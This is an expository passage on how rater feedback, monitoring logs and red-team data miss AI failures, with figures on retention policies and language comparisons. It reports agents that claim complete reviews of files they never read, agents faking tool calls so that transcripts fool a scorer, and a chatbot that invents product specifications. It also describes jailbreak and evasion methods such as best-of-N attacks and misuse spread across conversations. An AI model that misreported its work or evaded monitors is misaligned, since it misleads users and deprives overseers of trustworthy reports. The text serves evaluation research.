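In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files with planted defects. The researchers could check the work directly, and used logs to see which files each agent had opened. They counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's context.

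| What the agent did and reported | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and said so | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Someone who read only the reports would treat the agents in the first and last rows alike, although those in the last row missed 1.8 times as many defects. The candid agents missed the most defects, so a rater who rewarded only the number of defects found would tend to penalise candour as well.

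The researchers measured these rates on deliberately demanding tasks because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They warn against applying the rates to agents' work in general.

It is less certain whether feedback from poorly informed raters causes overclaiming. Smyth and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer a report that claims completeness to one that admits a gap, as Lang's theory would predict, but they didn't test this. They also suggest that overclaiming could arise if training tasks are so easy that agents always finish them, because doing the work and claiming to have done it would then always occur together, and agents wouldn't learn the difference.

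OpenAI's account of an earlier model, o3, supports the first explanation, because the company blamed graders for rewarding attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, so this training evidently didn't carry over to this kind of work.

### Consequences that arrive later

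A rater may see everything up to the moment of judging and still miss harm that comes later. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a rater who compares two short clips of a self-driving car, one taking a quick route along a cliff edge and the other a slow route inland. A rater who assumes expert driving after the clip ends will prefer the cliff route, and training on that preference may then teach a mediocre driver to take it. In a study with human raters, changing what they believed about an agent's abilities changed their preferences.

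Delaying the rating is an obvious remedy. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested it in *RLHS* with a shopping chatbot that could see product features hidden from the buyer. They trained one version on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given after the rater learned something about how the purchase turned out. During training, a larger language model played the raters and simulated the outcomes.

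In the final test, 200 people shopped for items that had to meet a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution. They rated the chatbot once after deciding whether to buy and again after buyers learned whether the item met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
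| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test on immediate ratings would have shown the two versions tied. The same kind of evidence reassured OpenAI before the GPT-4o update. In one example, the version trained on immediate ratings claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

The simulated outcomes can help even if they're inaccurate. The simulator isn't given the conversation, so the chatbot can't improve a product's simulated performance by praising it. But Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold in several stages.

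Shopping is also a favourable case for delayed ratings because buyers learn the truth when the product arrives. A tenant who was given a wrong rule might overpay for years without finding out, and would give the same rating if asked later.

### Raters who see different amounts

Comparisons between subgroups are distorted when some raters can see more faults than others. If every rater missed the same share of faults in every subject, the ratings would be too generous but might still rank subjects correctly.

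Suppose raters compare a correct but hesitant answer about rent law with a wrong but confident one. Those who spot the error choose the correct answer, and everyone else chooses the confident one. If housing lawyers spot the error 80% of the time and other people 10%, a pool with one lawyer in ten will choose the correct answer only 17% of the time. Lawyers would have to make up more than 57% of the pool for the correct answer to win most comparisons. If 70% of the same pool could spot a mistake in a recipe, their feedback would reward accuracy about cooking but confidence about law, and giving law questions more weight would reward confident wrong answers even more.

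Raters who see the same thing can also believe different things about it. In the first CUDA case, raters with 50% suspicion would train the agent to hide errors, whereas raters with 90% suspicion would train it to show them. Hiring only suspicious raters doesn't solve this, because their feedback trains the agent to make the pointless attempt in the second case.

Wen and colleagues provide limited evidence on how much raters differ, because they recruited experienced people for both tasks and didn't compare evaluators of different ability. They did find that feedback training of the model raised the error rates of 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward. The average increase was therefore not due to a few easily fooled people, although some evaluators' error rates did not rise.

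### What better tools uncover

Developers could show raters the whole log, or give them an AI system that reads it for them. Either would expose many background failures, because a log can show whether an agent opened a file, which tests it ran and where it pushed its changes.

People struggle to use such logs unaided. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite user studies in which an interface designed to help people find agents' errors raised users' confidence more than their accuracy.

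AI checkers vary widely in how well they catch unsupported claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to decide whether logs supported claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle. In a sample of 99 claims, it accepted 37 of the 63 that a human reader had found unsupported. Yang and colleagues used a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them. With guidance drawn from their catalogue of typical false claims, it caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

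That is good enough to improve measurement considerably. Training is harder, because rewarding agents for passing the checker favours the false claims in the 13% it misses. Agents may also interfere with the evidence. Smyth and colleagues cite an incident in which agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

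Logs don't settle everything, either. Yang and colleagues could not resolve 56 of 395 disputed claims because the records didn't establish the state of the work, and they left unresolved claims out of the checker's test. Logs also don't show whether an agent understood what it read. In Smyth's tasks, even when all the evidence for a planted defect had appeared in the agents' context, they reported it only 83% of the time.

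A model's written reasoning might fill some of that gap. OpenAI monitors this reasoning, along with the rest of the log, when it develops and uses GPT-6 Astra internally. But eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found the model's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

Demanding more visible evidence also has a drawback. In another of Lang's examples, an agent can install a package silently or with a long log that the rater would rather not read. If the rater doubts that a silent install succeeded, training favours printing the log.

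AI assistance should help most with subtle errors that a better-informed reader could find in the text. An AI checker with information about English law and where the tenant lived could catch the wrong rent rule from the transcript, but it couldn't determine whether the tenant later paid the increase.

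## What monitoring logs capture and what they miss

An AI checker could catch the wrong rent rule in the tenant's conversation only if somebody had kept the transcript, and many conversations leave none. A stored transcript can still go unnoticed, because automated checks may not flag it, people may never read it, and published summaries may omit it.

### What each contract leaves behind

AI companies usually keep consumer chats for a while. Anthropic stored prompts and answers on all its consumer plans even before it tightened its rules for businesses in 2026, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. OpenAI has never applied zero data retention to individual ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

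Businesses can often arrange for AI companies to keep much less of their data. Under OpenAI's zero data retention contracts, the main exception is images suspected of being child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps these for manual review because US law requires AI companies to report apparent cases.

Google Cloud offers Google's own models and those of other companies, and its logging rules vary by model. Classifiers check the traffic to most of Google's models, and Google may log a customer's prompts only if the classifiers detect suspicious activity that needs investigation. It can keep those prompts for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read them. This rule covers customers on the standard online terms. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default, so Google does not log their prompts even when the classifiers flag suspicious activity.

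Google treats other companies' most capable models more strictly. It logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days when customers use Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos or OpenAI's GPT Astra and Sol, unless the model's maker has approved zero retention for the project. Google's category for its own frontier models so far contains only a version of Gemini 4 Argon labelled "Cyber Permissive". Google may log this model's prompts and responses for up to 30 days, but the logs stay inside the customer's environment.

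Anthropic has moved furthest towards keeping records. Since 9 June 2026 it has required 30-day retention for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, on every platform that offers them. Older models stay under each customer's existing terms.

| Route to the model | What the company keeps if no check raises a flag | What it keeps after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer plans | The chat, for a period that depends on the user's choices | The chat for up to two years, safety scores for up to seven |
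| OpenAI, zero data retention | Nothing | The type of suspected misuse, plus any suspected child abuse images |
| Most Google models, online terms | Nothing | Prompts, for up to 90 days |
| Most Google models, Master Agreement | Nothing | No prompts, by default |
| Other companies' advanced models on Google Cloud | Everything, for up to 30 days | Everything, for up to 30 days |
| Anthropic's Covered Models, business accounts | Everything, for 30 days | Everything, and for longer during a safety investigation |

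These rules create different statistical problems. If a company logs everything, whether a conversation is recorded doesn't depend on how it went. Under zero data retention, overlap fails because a bank or hospital with such a contract leaves no records to reweight. A company that logs conversations only after they are flagged has records from many customers, but which conversations it records depends on how a fallible classifier judges their content. Its log will be full of suspicious prompts and will contain nothing about the misuse the classifier missed.

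A retention rule can also change who uses the model. Many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5 because of its 30-day retention requirement, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. So did the ARC Prize Foundation, which didn't want to expose its benchmark's private test questions. Fable 5's logs then covered nearly all of its traffic, but some of the most privacy-conscious customers had taken their traffic elsewhere.

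*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the compromise Anthropic then offered. Customers can keep the 30 days of data in cloud storage they control. Anthropic's automated systems scan it for serious misuse and send any flags directly to the customer, whose own staff review them.

Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists models up to 9 November 2026, 30-day retention remains the default, and the new safeguards are to be phased in starting in autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications, so some of the customers who stayed away in June can return without leaving records. If the share of logged conversations that are flagged changes over the same months, the reason may be a change in the mix of customers in the log.

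### Misuse spread over several conversations

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that some misuse is visible only across many requests. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gives an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Each question could come from an ordinary security researcher.

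A check that discards each request before reading the next can't combine evidence across requests. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is planning an attack, and attackers are ten times as likely as other customers to ask any one of these questions. After one question, the odds that the customer is an attacker are about 1 to 1,000, which hardly justifies blocking anyone. After four, the odds are about even, assuming that asking one question doesn't make an innocent customer more likely to ask the next. For security researchers it probably does, so the real odds would be lower. If the check considers only the latest question, the odds stay at about 1 to 1,000 however many the customer asks.

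Until recently, every check OpenAI ran on zero-retention traffic judged each interaction on its own. In August 2026 the company previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions while the content stays in storage the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the content, encrypted with the customer's keys. In both versions, OpenAI's staff receive only a limited signal about the type of activity.

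OpenAI began introducing the system in phases on 22 September, according to the consultancy Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. The system stores an interaction only when a classifier refers it or a sampling policy selects it. It then encrypts the prompt and response and keeps them in the customer's storage for 30 days.

Whether a policy samples by interaction or by account matters for misuse made up of harmless-looking parts, because a classifier is unlikely to refer any of them. Suppose a policy samples one interaction in ten, each independently. The chance of storing both parts of a two-question pattern is 1%, and the chance of storing all of a four-question pattern is 0.01%. If the policy instead samples one account in ten and stores everything from it, the chance of storing all four questions from an attacker's account is 10%. That is a thousand times more likely,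 though both policies store the same amount of data on average.

Best-of-N jailbreaking is easier to detect from partial records. An attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. If each has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 300 attempts will succeed about 95% of the time. A one-in-ten sample would still contain around 30 near-identical requests, enough to reveal the method, although it would probably miss the attempt that worked.

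Neither company's system would help with the tenant, because both look for serious misuse. Even if the letting agency stored an encrypted copy of the conversation for 30 days, nothing would prompt the agency to read it.

### Reviewing only what a classifier flags

A stored conversation may never be read by a person. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the conversations retained from Covered Models. A small group of approved reviewers can get access through a controlled process, for example when automated systems flag possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Google's staff likewise assess prompts that its classifiers have flagged. These are sensible protections for customers, but they mean that people mostly review conversations a classifier has already flagged.

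Researchers call this a *selective labels* problem, meaning that an earlier decision determines which cases get a verdict, as with the bail algorithms in Liu, Molinari and Velez's study. Medical researchers identified a closely related problem decades earlier, which statisticians call *verification bias*. If doctors give a definitive examination only to patients who screen positive, they never find the patients whom the screening missed, and the screening looks better than it is. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trace the idea to work published in 1978 and 1983.

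Suppose an assistant handles 500,000 conversations in each of two languages, A and B, and 500 conversations in each language violate the usage policy. The company's classifier flags 90% of the violations in A but only 30% of those in B, and it raises no false alarms. Reviewers read every flagged conversation and judge it correctly.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 500,000 | 500,000 |
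| Violations | 500 | 500 |
| Violations that the classifier flags | 450 | 150 |
| Flags that reviewers confirm | 450 | 150 |
| Violations that nobody sees | 50 | 350 |
| Catch rate calculated from reviewed cases | 100% | 100% |
| True catch rate | 90% | 30% |

The log shows three times as many violations in A, so the company may conclude that A's speakers misuse the assistant more. Reviewing the flags doesn't correct that impression, because it only measures precision, the chance that a flagged conversation is a violation, which is perfect in both languages. The company also needs to know the chance that a violation gets flagged, which it can't calculate without knowing how many violations it missed.

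Like the ratings in the earlier example, the 150 confirmed flags in B fit many explanations, from 150 violations and a classifier that catches them all to 1,500 violations and a 10% catch rate. Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations would help distinguish between these. The company could also write a set of violations, translate them into both languages and count how many the classifier catches, though translated examples may lack the slang and code words that real users use.

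Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If engineers improve the classifier until it catches 60% of violations in B, recorded violations will double from 150 to 300 even though users behave as before. A manager who sees only the chart may think that a new safeguard has failed. The recorded number can also fall because people in B learn to phrase forbidden requests in ways the classifier doesn't recognise.

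Selective labels can also teach a model something false. Schubert and colleagues studied models that detect blocked arteries from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors confirm the diagnosis with an invasive test that they give to only some patients. Patients with alarming ECGs are likely to get the test, while those with normal-looking ECGs get it mainly when something else worries the doctor, such as severe symptoms or an abnormal blood result.

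The researchers' simulation shows how this distorts the records. Some of its patients have disease that is visible on an ECG, and others have disease that isn't. The invisible kind is equally common at every ECG reading, but it usually produces other warning signs that lead to testing. With the simulation's testing rates, and assuming that 10% of all patients have the invisible kind, the share of patients with either kind of disease is as follows.

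| | Tested patients | Untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Most normal ECG | 43.1% | 7.2% |
| Most abnormal ECG | 41.5% | 41.5% |

A model trained on tested patients would learn that a normal ECG indicates slightly higher risk than an abnormal one. But among untested patients, where doctors would most like help finding missed disease, an abnormal ECG indicates almost six times the risk of a normal one.

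Something similar happened with real patients. Schubert and colleagues trained three models on patients who had received the invasive test, then measured how often each model ranked a patient with a bad outcome above a patient without one. The models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 among tested patients but between 0.381 and 0.478 among untested ones, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The comparison isn't exact because untested patients had no confirmed diagnosis. The researchers used major heart events in the following 30 days as a substitute, which may explain some of the drop, but probably not all of it. Models trained on types of heart attack that show up clearly on an ECG still scored between 0.680 and 0.709, while one trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310.

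A safety classifier trained on reviewed conversations could go wrong in the same way. Suppose reviewers open innocent-looking conversations mainly when something outside the text, such as a stolen payment card, has made them suspicious of the account. Innocent-looking conversations will then involve misuse much more often in the reviewed cases than in ordinary traffic. It would help to give the classifier the payment card information, or to train it only on kinds of misuse that are recognisable from the text.

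Moving review to the customer adds another selection effect. Under Anthropic's new safeguards, employees of the bank or law firm that received a flag find out whether it was right. OpenAI's customers can choose to share information to appeal a decision, explain legitimate activity or support an investigation. Customers have an obvious reason to contest false alarms and less reason to send evidence that a flag was correct, so a company that relied on what they shared could overestimate how many false alarms its classifier raises.

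### Eleven months without classifiers

Sometimes a whole group of users goes unmonitored by mistake. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its periodic risk report that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on its human-feedback platforms. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with those safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people used the platforms during that period, generating about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

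These were the paid raters whose judgements help train models. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic acknowledged that the screening at many vendors could not have kept out people seeking to build such weapons. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of just scoring prepared answers.

A setting intended for internal use caused the gap. It turned off both blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to reviewers. The usual safety records would have contained no biological misuse on these platforms, whether or not anyone had attempted it. Anthropic's previous risk report, published in February while the gap was still open, had not considered the platforms as a source of risk.

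Because the raw transcripts still existed, Anthropic could have Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that a person had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these on the same infrastructure, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

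That result is fairly reassuring, and far better than having no transcripts to search, but it depends on Sonnet 5's catch rate, since staff were unlikely to read a harmful conversation that Sonnet 5 hadn't flagged. The red-teaming transcripts are another weak point, because a malicious red-teamer's conversations would have looked like part of the job. Anthropic noted that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. If the 30 transcripts were drawn at random from the 378, finding nothing clearly concerning in them is consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to about 34 concerning ones in the whole set.

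Anthropic said the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and raised its assessment of the risk that its models had posed in February from very low to low. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks Anthropic is right to worry about similar mistakes, and points out how long they last and how much traffic they affect. Companies' monitoring of their own AI agents is also uneven.

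The inference is reasonable because the company's ordinary records could not have revealed the gap. A classifier that runs and finds nothing produces much the same records as one that never runs, unless somebody also counts the conversations it examined. Comparing that count with total traffic on each platform would have shown zero conversations examined out of millions. This comparison requires no human reading or judgement of content, but it does require a complete list of platforms, and the February report had left these platforms out.

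An outside tip in April 2026 revealed a second incident on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route had been open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, which suggests that the delay was in finding the problem rather than in knowing how to respond.

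### What outside researchers receive

Academics and independent groups see much less than the company does. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied real use of Claude without reading any conversations.

Researchers using a tool called Anthropic Insights write a fixed set of questions, such as what task the user is working on or whether the assistant pushes back. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers the questions for each one. The tool counts the multiple-choice answers and groups similar open-ended answers into clusters. Claude writes a short description of each cluster, and the researchers receive these descriptions and the counts.

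The pilot excluded some users before sampling began. Anthropic drew about 250,000 conversations for each team from people on its Free, Pro and Max plans, leaving out Team, Enterprise and API customers. A letting agency's help desk that ran on Claude through the API, for example, could not have appeared in the sample. METR studied the coding tool Claude Code, and its sample included only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. People who are careful about privacy may use coding agents differently, so METR's conclusions may not apply to all consumers.

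The tool then drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. Suppose the minimum is 200 conversations. A use that makes up one in 2,000 conversations would appear in about 125 of the 250,000 sampled, so the tool would drop its cluster. If Claude handled 100 million consumer conversations in the sampling period, that use would have occurred 50,000 times. Because the minimum applies to the count in the sample, a larger sample with the same minimum could include such a use, while a higher minimum would also remove uses that are more common.

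Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the released clusters. They couldn't identify anyone, but they did link one cluster to a popular open-source project whose wording had carried over into the cluster's description. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy violation, because many unrelated people use the project, but still plans to substantially increase the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies.

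Some small clusters remain in the results because they are merged with others, but a merged cluster may combine distinct activities, so a researcher can't tell whether a pattern belongs to one of them or to all. About a tenth of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics, yet the tool assigns each conversation to a single cluster.

Anthropic's staff also removed or redacted some clusters by hand, for reasons including poor quality and descriptions of how users got around safeguards. They shared most clusters describing attempted misuse.

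| Team | Share of open-ended clusters removed or redacted | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

These shares are small, but the Stanford clusters held more than twice as many conversations as an average cluster, so the manual review affected more than rare uses. Oxford's figures also leave out one question, which Anthropic removed because it suspected badly worded instructions had produced misleading clusters.

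The remaining data can overstate harm. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one, even if it is trivial. The instructions for writing descriptions also favour naming harmful behaviour clearly, so a cluster's label may fit its worst conversations better than its typical ones. Anthropic validated the tool's accuracy on conversation topics, but not on judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' feelings. It strongly advises against using the clusters to measure how common a harm is, and recommends classifiers with fixed categories instead.

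A researcher could therefore overestimate a common harm and miss a rare one in the same dataset. The minimum sizes and exclusions apply to what the pilot's researchers received, not to Anthropic's own safety checks, so they do not limit its enforcement against misuse.

Anthropic's other publications are selective in ways that suit their purposes. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) presents some of the misuse cases the company found between December 2025 and August 2026. These show what attackers have tried, but a reader can't use them to estimate the number of attackers. Anthropic's transparency report for the European Union describes content moderation only for the Claude.ai features that fall under the Digital Services Act. Even together, these publications don't cover all use, because conversations through business systems are largely missing from both the research pilot and the moderation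 figures.

### Privacy and the people most watched

The strongest practical argument for keeping logs is that a company can't search conversations it has deleted. If the raters' platforms had worked under zero data retention, Anthropic would have learned in April 2026 that its classifiers had been off for eleven months, but it couldn't have checked what happened. Logs also benefit customers, because Anthropic reports that some misuse involves credentials stolen from businesses, which are hard to detect without comparing an account's activity over time.

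One argument against logging is that the data is often confidential. Lawyers handle privileged documents, hospitals handle medical records, and rules often restrict who may see either. Anyone who keeps such data risks having it stolen or being ordered to give it to a court. In the copyright suit brought by the *New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports OpenAI's statement that customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never kept their data.

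Customers also can't easily predict what will lead to a human reading their words. Anthropic decides for itself which content to flag and keep for longer. When the two companies announced their new systems, neither had published its criteria for treating something as unsafe or as a cyberattack. Neither had commissioned and published an independent audit of its design.

Storing the data with the customer addresses only some of these objections. The AI company no longer holds the logs, and customers can hold the encryption keys. But the company's software still has to read the conversations to scan them, so promising that employees can't see the data is weaker than promising that no system can. It's also unclear whether a court could order a customer to hand over these logs in a case against the AI company.

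Logging intrudes on some users' privacy more than others'. In the example with two languages, the company could try to catch more violations in B by making the classifier more sensitive. Suppose this raises the catch rate from 30% to 90% but also flags 0.5% of harmless conversations. The company would catch 300 more violations, and reviewers would open about 2,500 harmless conversations, or roughly eight for each extra violation. Users of A would lose no privacy from the change, because their classifier already worked well. A better classifier for B would avoid this trade-off, but building one requires someone to collect and read examples in B.

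The burden can also fall on people who write about sensitive subjects for good reasons, such as a biologist asking about a pathogen or a security engineer testing an employer's network. If they are flagged more often, reviewers will read more of their work and find some real misuse, as they would in other groups' work if they read it as carefully. That can make the group look worse and attract still more scrutiny.

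Under Anthropic's privacy rules, a data release is harmful if it reveals something sensitive about the members of one recognisable religious congregation, even if it identifies no individual. The acceptable size of a cluster depends on its subject. Narrowing a cluster to twenty real people matters less if they all like swimming than if they all asked how to end a relationship. Dropping small clusters from published data protects small groups, but it also prevents outside researchers from noticing if Claude serves those groups badly. Researchers could instead ask members for permission to study their conversations, but they would then hear only from those who agree.

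Sending flags to the customer instead of Anthropic lets a bank keep confidential material inside the bank. But if an employee asks the bank's assistant about something personal and the exchange is flagged by mistake, a colleague in the security department would read it. The employee might well prefer that a stranger at Anthropic read it instead.

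## Which failures red-team data can and cannot reveal

Red-teamers write their own conversations, so their work intrudes on nobody's privacy. They can also test situations that rarely appear in logs, including some that no customer has encountered yet. But they find only failures that they think to look for and can recognise. How organisers recruit, instruct and pay them affects both what they look for and what they can recognise.

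### Who attacks, and for what reward

A small group of people can produce most of the attacks in a red-team dataset. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) recruited 324 people in the United States, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and collected 38,961 attacks on chatbots. About 50 of these people produced about 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for everyone else.

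Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, so they could earn more by working faster. Some reused one template many times with small changes, which added attacks to the dataset but little variety.

The instructions also affected what the data covered. Ganguli and colleagues asked people to make the assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", and the most common subjects in a labelled sample were discrimination, hate speech and violence. The models were trained partly on Python code, but the researchers saw no attacks that tried to make them write harmful programs. In informal testing, Anthropic's staff had also found types of attack that worked but never appeared in the dataset. Of the 115 workers who completed a demographic survey, none was under 25 and only one was Hispanic.

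These gaps matter less when comparing models. Ganguli and colleagues assigned testers to models at random, so the same habits affected every model. Their main comparisons held up when they adjusted for the most prolific workers and for differences in skill. The dataset is therefore better evidence of which models these people found harder to attack than of all the ways those models could fail.

It's also uncertain which attacks worked. The worker who carried out each attack rated its success on a five-point scale, and three reviewers later did the same for a sample of 1,000 conversations. Agreement among the four ratings was 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. Some attacks asked for technical instructions that the workers may not have known enough to evaluate.

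Prizes can attract much more effort without widening the range of failures people look for. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs public red-teaming contests, held a month-long challenge with the UK's AI Security Institute and offered $171,800 in prizes. Participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times, an average of about 1,400 successes for each of 44 harmful behaviours. The organisers had chosen those behaviours in advance, and the contest gave participants no reason to look for others.

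### Comparing languages

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has run two challenges to test models in Asian languages. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the first brought together 54 experts from nine countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology. They tested four models for cultural bias, in English and in a language of their own country, using the kinds of prompts an ordinary user might write. They flagged answers they thought were biased, and an annotator decided whether to accept each flag.

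Annotators accepted 408 of 829 flags in English (49.2%) and 927 of 1,380 in the regional languages (67.2%). IMDA says this may mean safeguards are weaker outside English, but cautions that the testers' language skills and other factors could have affected the result.

One of those factors is who did the grading. IMDA-affiliated staff graded the English answers, while an annotator from each country graded the answers in its language. The share of flags they accept is

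accepted share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

where p is the share of flagged answers that really are biased, a is the chance that an annotator accepts a flag on a biased answer, and b is the chance that they accept one on an unbiased answer. Suppose p is 60% in every language. If a is 75% and b is 10% in English, annotators accept 49% of flags. If a is 95% and b is 25% in the regional languages, they accept 67%. Differences between graders could therefore produce the whole gap even if the models behaved identically.

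The larger number of regional flags could mean that the models gave more biased answers in those languages, or that people notice an insult more readily in their mother tongue.

The scoring also favoured short conversations. A finding earned three points if it took one prompt but only one point if it took three, because the organisers wanted short examples for a future benchmark. IMDA reports that 86.1% of the accepted findings needed only one prompt, but the scoring makes this weaker evidence that bias is easy to elicit. It also discouraged the long conversations in which other kinds of bias might have appeared.

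*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise that kept the prompts the same across languages. AI safety institutes and other government bodies from several countries, including Japan, Kenya and the UK, translated English test prompts into nine other languages and gave them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. People and a third language model then judged whether each answer was acceptable.

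Human evaluators judged the two models' answers acceptable 85.1% and 73.7% of the time on average. Results tended to be slightly worse in other languages than in English, by no more than roughly 10 to 15%. The weakest results were for jailbreaks, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, though, results were worse in English than in other languages.

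Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the models' answers, not to the annotators' subjectivity. This is much better evidence about the models than Singapore's acceptance rates. But some of those mismatches may be failures in English. The Canadian team that tested Cantonese found that cases where only the English answer was acceptable were about as common as cases where only the Cantonese answer was.

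The language model judge was much less consistent. It disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. In the most common type of disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that began with a warning but then provided harmful material. A developer who relied on the judge would therefore tend to overestimate safety, and by more in some languages than in others. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) warns that safety training can weaken particularly in languages with less training data. However, the judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese, a language with plenty of training data.

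A translated prompt may no longer test what the original did. Cantonese annotators in Canada found that one prompt about copyright tested nothing, because the work was already out of copyright there. Translated prompts also miss harms that only a native speaker would have thought to test. Most languages had few annotators, and each test was run only once.

In Singapore's second challenge (IMDA, 2026), more than 80 testers from 14 countries had three hours to extract hidden text from simulated AI applications. They attempted the same seven tasks in English and in a regional language. A submission counted only if it matched the hidden text, so the challenge largely did without graders.

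IMDA sorted the testers' techniques into four categories. In one, 21.6% of attempts succeeded in English and 52.5% in the regional languages. In another, attempts succeeded more often in English, at 37.6% against 26.3%. In a third, the rates were almost equal, at 46.3% and 47.3%. An average over all four would hide these differences, and a developer who fixed only the English weaknesses would leave others unfixed. Vietnamese testers also found that a strategy that worked quickly in their language was much less effective in others, such as Malay.

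Some of the differences may still come from how the test was run. Each country tested only one of two underlying models in its own language, so a gap between Khmer and Thai could reflect a difference between the models. The testers may also have been more inventive in one language than the other. Because a task lost value as more people solved it, the scoring rewarded working quickly over searching widely.

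Success rates from different exercises are even harder to compare. Singapore's 49.2% is a share of flagged answers, while Gray Swan's 3.4% is a share of attempts, so these figures don't show that Gray Swan's models were safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two rates are comparable only if they are valid measurements of comparable quantities. The number of attempts allowed per goal can also change the rate. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the expected success rate is 5% with one attempt per goal, but about 64% with 20 attempts when any success counts.

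### Why automated attackers repeat themselves

Developers also use language models to write attacks, which is much cheaper than hiring people. But a model trained only to write successful attacks tends to repeat whatever works best, for the same reason that the assistant in the earlier example learned to give nearly every tenant a short answer.

Suppose an attacking model starts out using two kinds of attack equally often, one that succeeds 30% of the time and another that succeeds 20% of the time. If the training objective has the same form as before, with success as the reward and a penalty strength τ of 0.02, training multiplies the odds of choosing the better attack by exp(0.1 / 0.02), or about 148. The model then uses that attack more than 99% of the time. Its success rate rises from 25% to almost 30%, but the developer stops learning about a weakness that the other attack would expose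 in one attempt out of five. A third kind of attack that the model never tried would earn no reward, however well it worked.

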